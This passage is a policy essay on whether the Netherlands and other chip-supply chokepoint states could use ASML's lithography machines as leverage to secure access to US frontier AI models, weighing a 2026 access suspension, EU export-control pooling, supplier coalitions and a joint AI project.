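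An embargo on chipmaking machines also becomes a weaker threat as AGI gets closer, because withholding new machines mainly limits production in later years. Stopping maintenance or withholding memory chips from data centres under construction would have an effect sooner. South Korea may therefore have a better last-minute threat than the Netherlands.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department cut allies off from some advanced AI by ordering the American company Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. To be sure of complying, Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone. It understood that officials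 were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but it considered the problem too minor to justify the order.

Mythos 5 is very good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic had released it only to selected organisations. The European Union had just negotiated access for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

Allied governments responded by asking Washington to restore access. Britain sought an exemption, and City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* quotes a source who gave the request "zero chance". The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the EU opened its own talks with the White House. Politicians also called for European models and shared computing capacity, but none of the reactions collected in Nolan's *The shutdown of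 Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) included a threat to withhold machines or chips.

The Dutch government was busy defending ASML. DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026) appeared a week into the suspension. Sterling reported for Reuters that the Dutch trade minister was visiting Washington on 23 June to lobby against the MATCH Act when the Netherlands announced that it would join Pax Silica. This was eleven days after the country lost access to the best American models, and the two governments are not known to have linked the issues.

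The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. ENISA could not begin testing Mythos 5 until September, and by then Anthropic had a newer version that the agency could not use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

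### How much the suspension tested

The Dutch had little reason to make a costly threat in June. Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary responsible for digital policy, told parliament that losing the models had little direct effect on competitiveness because good alternatives remained. Aerdts (2026) pointed out in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over AI* that American users had lost them too.

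A week into the suspension, AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) predicted that Washington would back down, because the order also barred foreign staff who were crucial to developing new models in American laboratories. If so, the need for foreign researchers gave the United States a stronger reason to restore access than the need for foreign machines did.

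The episode is fairly good evidence that a short, limited cut-off will not lead a chokepoint state to threaten an embargo. But Forethought has in mind a long exclusion from much more powerful systems, and the episode is poor evidence about that.

Dutch members of parliament Oualhadj and El Boujdaini (2026) asked what the government was doing to develop more technologies that others depend on, like ASML's, so that the Netherlands would be less likely to lose access to AI. In reply, Aerdts (2026) cited only general competitiveness policies. She also said the government does not publicly discuss its preparations for geopolitical incidents, so it may have plans that parliament could hear about only in confidence.

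Dutch government policy has at least moved in that direction. *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie*, which the government sent to parliament two days after Fable 5 returned, calls the role of the country's chip industry indispensable. Its goals include using that position strategically and securing access to the most advanced models.

### What an embargo would cost the Netherlands

*Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) makes the most direct case against such threats. ASML got less than 1 per cent of its 2025 revenue from Europe, so an embargo would cut it off from the customers that keep it in business. The United States could also retaliate, and the Netherlands has no legal power over American companies to match Washington's power over ASML. Casteels concludes that the Dutch side is much more dependent.

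Withholding ASML's machines would also first hurt governments that the Netherlands might want as allies against Washington. ASML's largest customer is TSMC, and the Netherlands could hurt American chip designers mainly by cutting off machines to fabs in Taiwan and South Korea.

A threat of this kind can work when the costs fall differently, as the Netherlands learned in 2025. The Dutch government had frozen the assets of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. Bruegel describes how Beijing retaliated by blocking exports of Nexperia chips made in Hamburg and sent to China for cutting and packaging. Although the chips were simple, European carmakers panicked, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention.

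Beijing controlled the exports by itself, the shortage threatened car production almost at once, and the sales were small for an economy the size of China's. A Dutch embargo on EUV machines would have none of these advantages. It would take effect slowly, hurt the Netherlands' most valuable company, and challenge an ally that protects the country.

### Moving the decision to Brussels

Some proposals would make the Netherlands harder to punish by giving the EU control over ASML's exports. According to the European Commission, EU law currently contains a common list of sensitive goods that every member state must control. Each government still decides which licences to grant.

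Schenk (2026), in *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond*, argues that deciding alone exposes the Dutch government to all the pressure and retaliation over ASML. If the EU decided instead, the member states would share the consequences, and no foreign government could get its way by pressing just one of them. This would help the Netherlands resist demands for new restrictions, because a Dutch minister could truthfully say that the decision was not hers to make.

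It would help the Dutch much less in threatening to withhold machines, because they would need other governments to agree, including some that have no lithography industry and could lose a lot of trade with the United States. Washington could defeat the threat by persuading enough of them not to agree.

The effect would depend on what happened when governments disagreed. If ASML could export unless the EU voted to stop it, a few reluctant members could prevent an embargo, whereas a few determined members could impose one if exports required a vote of approval. Requiring approval would make the threat more credible, but it would also expose the Netherlands to holdouts, because other governments could block ASML's ordinary sales to win concessions on unrelated matters.

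Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026), a fictional scenario by a group of AI researchers and writers, describes the first kind of failure. The United States forces the Netherlands to stop selling older machines to China, and other EU member states do little to help. A year later, the EU considers using its strongest trade weapon to get better access to American AI, but too few governments vote for it. The first part resembles what the Dutch experienced in the DUV talks, but the scenario is not evidence that these events will happen.

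Full pooling looks unlikely. Bora and Rueda (2025) found that EU legislation had produced only ways of coordinating national policies, and that larger member states were resisting more. Bruegel adds that pooling would be difficult in practice because national intelligence services hold the information needed to judge an export and national officials know the companies.

Bruegel suggests copying the EU's system for screening foreign investments. Governments would keep the final decision but share information and consult one another, and the Commission would give an opinion on cases that affected several countries. Dutch ministers would still face the pressure, though a Commission opinion would make their decisions somewhat easier to defend. The Commission has begun a wider review, and *EU dual-use goods exporters asked for input* (Yang, 2026) reported in July that it was about to consult exporters.

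### Interlocking shields

Chokepoint states could also act together without the EU. Pham and Scholten call this the "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers interlocked their shields. No company in the chip supply chain can produce chips alone, and the chain breaks if any essential supplier is missing.

Pham and Scholten explain how the chip supply chain might deter China from invading Taiwan. China could capture TSMC's fabs but not the foreign suppliers that keep them running, so the invasion would gain it little. The argument works less well against the United States, because some of the suppliers are American. If the other suppliers stopped cooperating with the United States, they would lose the American software and parts that their own production needs.

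If every supplier is necessary, one refusal is enough to stop production, and a second or third would add little to the damage. Acting together would still protect the allies, because Washington could not play them off against one another. It would have to punish several at once, which would hurt the United States much more than punishing one. But each government would prefer the others to take the risk, since all of them would gain from better access to AI whichever one had refused to supply.

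AI Frontiers recommends that the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and others combine their leverage, and argues that the United States cannot keep restricting its models for long while it relies on allied components and talent. Europe 2031 proposes a small coalition including the Netherlands, Germany, France, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. It would use its members' positions in the supply chain to demand access to advanced models or safer ones.

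The governments would have to agree beforehand on what would trigger and end a joint response. In June 2026 they had no such agreement, and Britain and the EU negotiated separately. Japan and South Korea would also have to risk their American military protection, and Taiwan has even more to lose.

Allies could use the same position in a less hostile way by making their cooperation on one kind of export control depend on being consulted about another. The German Marshall Fund argues that no credible controls on advanced AI can work without Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes before they escalate. Allies could ask for advance notice of any future cut-off in return for enforcing controls on chipmaking machines. A threat to relax that enforcement would be easier to carry out than a threat to stop supplying TSMC, although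 the MATCH Act is designed to make even that threat less useful.

### A project without the United States

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research but too little computing capacity to compete alone, build advanced models together without the United States or China. Their leverage would come from having their own models. The blueprint leaves the voting rules to the founders but warns against slow decisions by consensus.

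A shared AI model would reduce what its owners lose if talks with the United States fail, whereas an embargo would increase what the United States loses. Suppose access to American AI is worth 100 to the Netherlands and a shared model would provide 70 of that. The Dutch would then lose 30 rather than 100 if they were cut off, and they could refuse American demands without threatening anyone. They would also depend less on whether their partners were willing to risk an embargo.

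The difficulty with the bridge powers' plan is its cost. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, which a group of rich countries could afford. At the same growth rate, it would cost about $38 billion in 2030. Forethought expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which would make the plan unaffordable.

Money alone may not be enough, either. Meta is investing $125 billion this year and still trails OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AI Frontiers. Abecassis and colleagues hope to attract researchers home, since 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who already work for American companies and might not want to leave.

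Governments have so far been reluctant to pay. The Dutch government decided not to fund a share of Europe's planned AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. When Oualhadj and El Boujdaini asked it to reconsider, Aerdts replied for the government that the market should finance the gigafactories entirely.

The plan also relies on American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge. The US government could bar Nvidia from selling chips to a rival project. The members would then need either their own chips or a believable threat to withhold the machines used to make Nvidia's chips.
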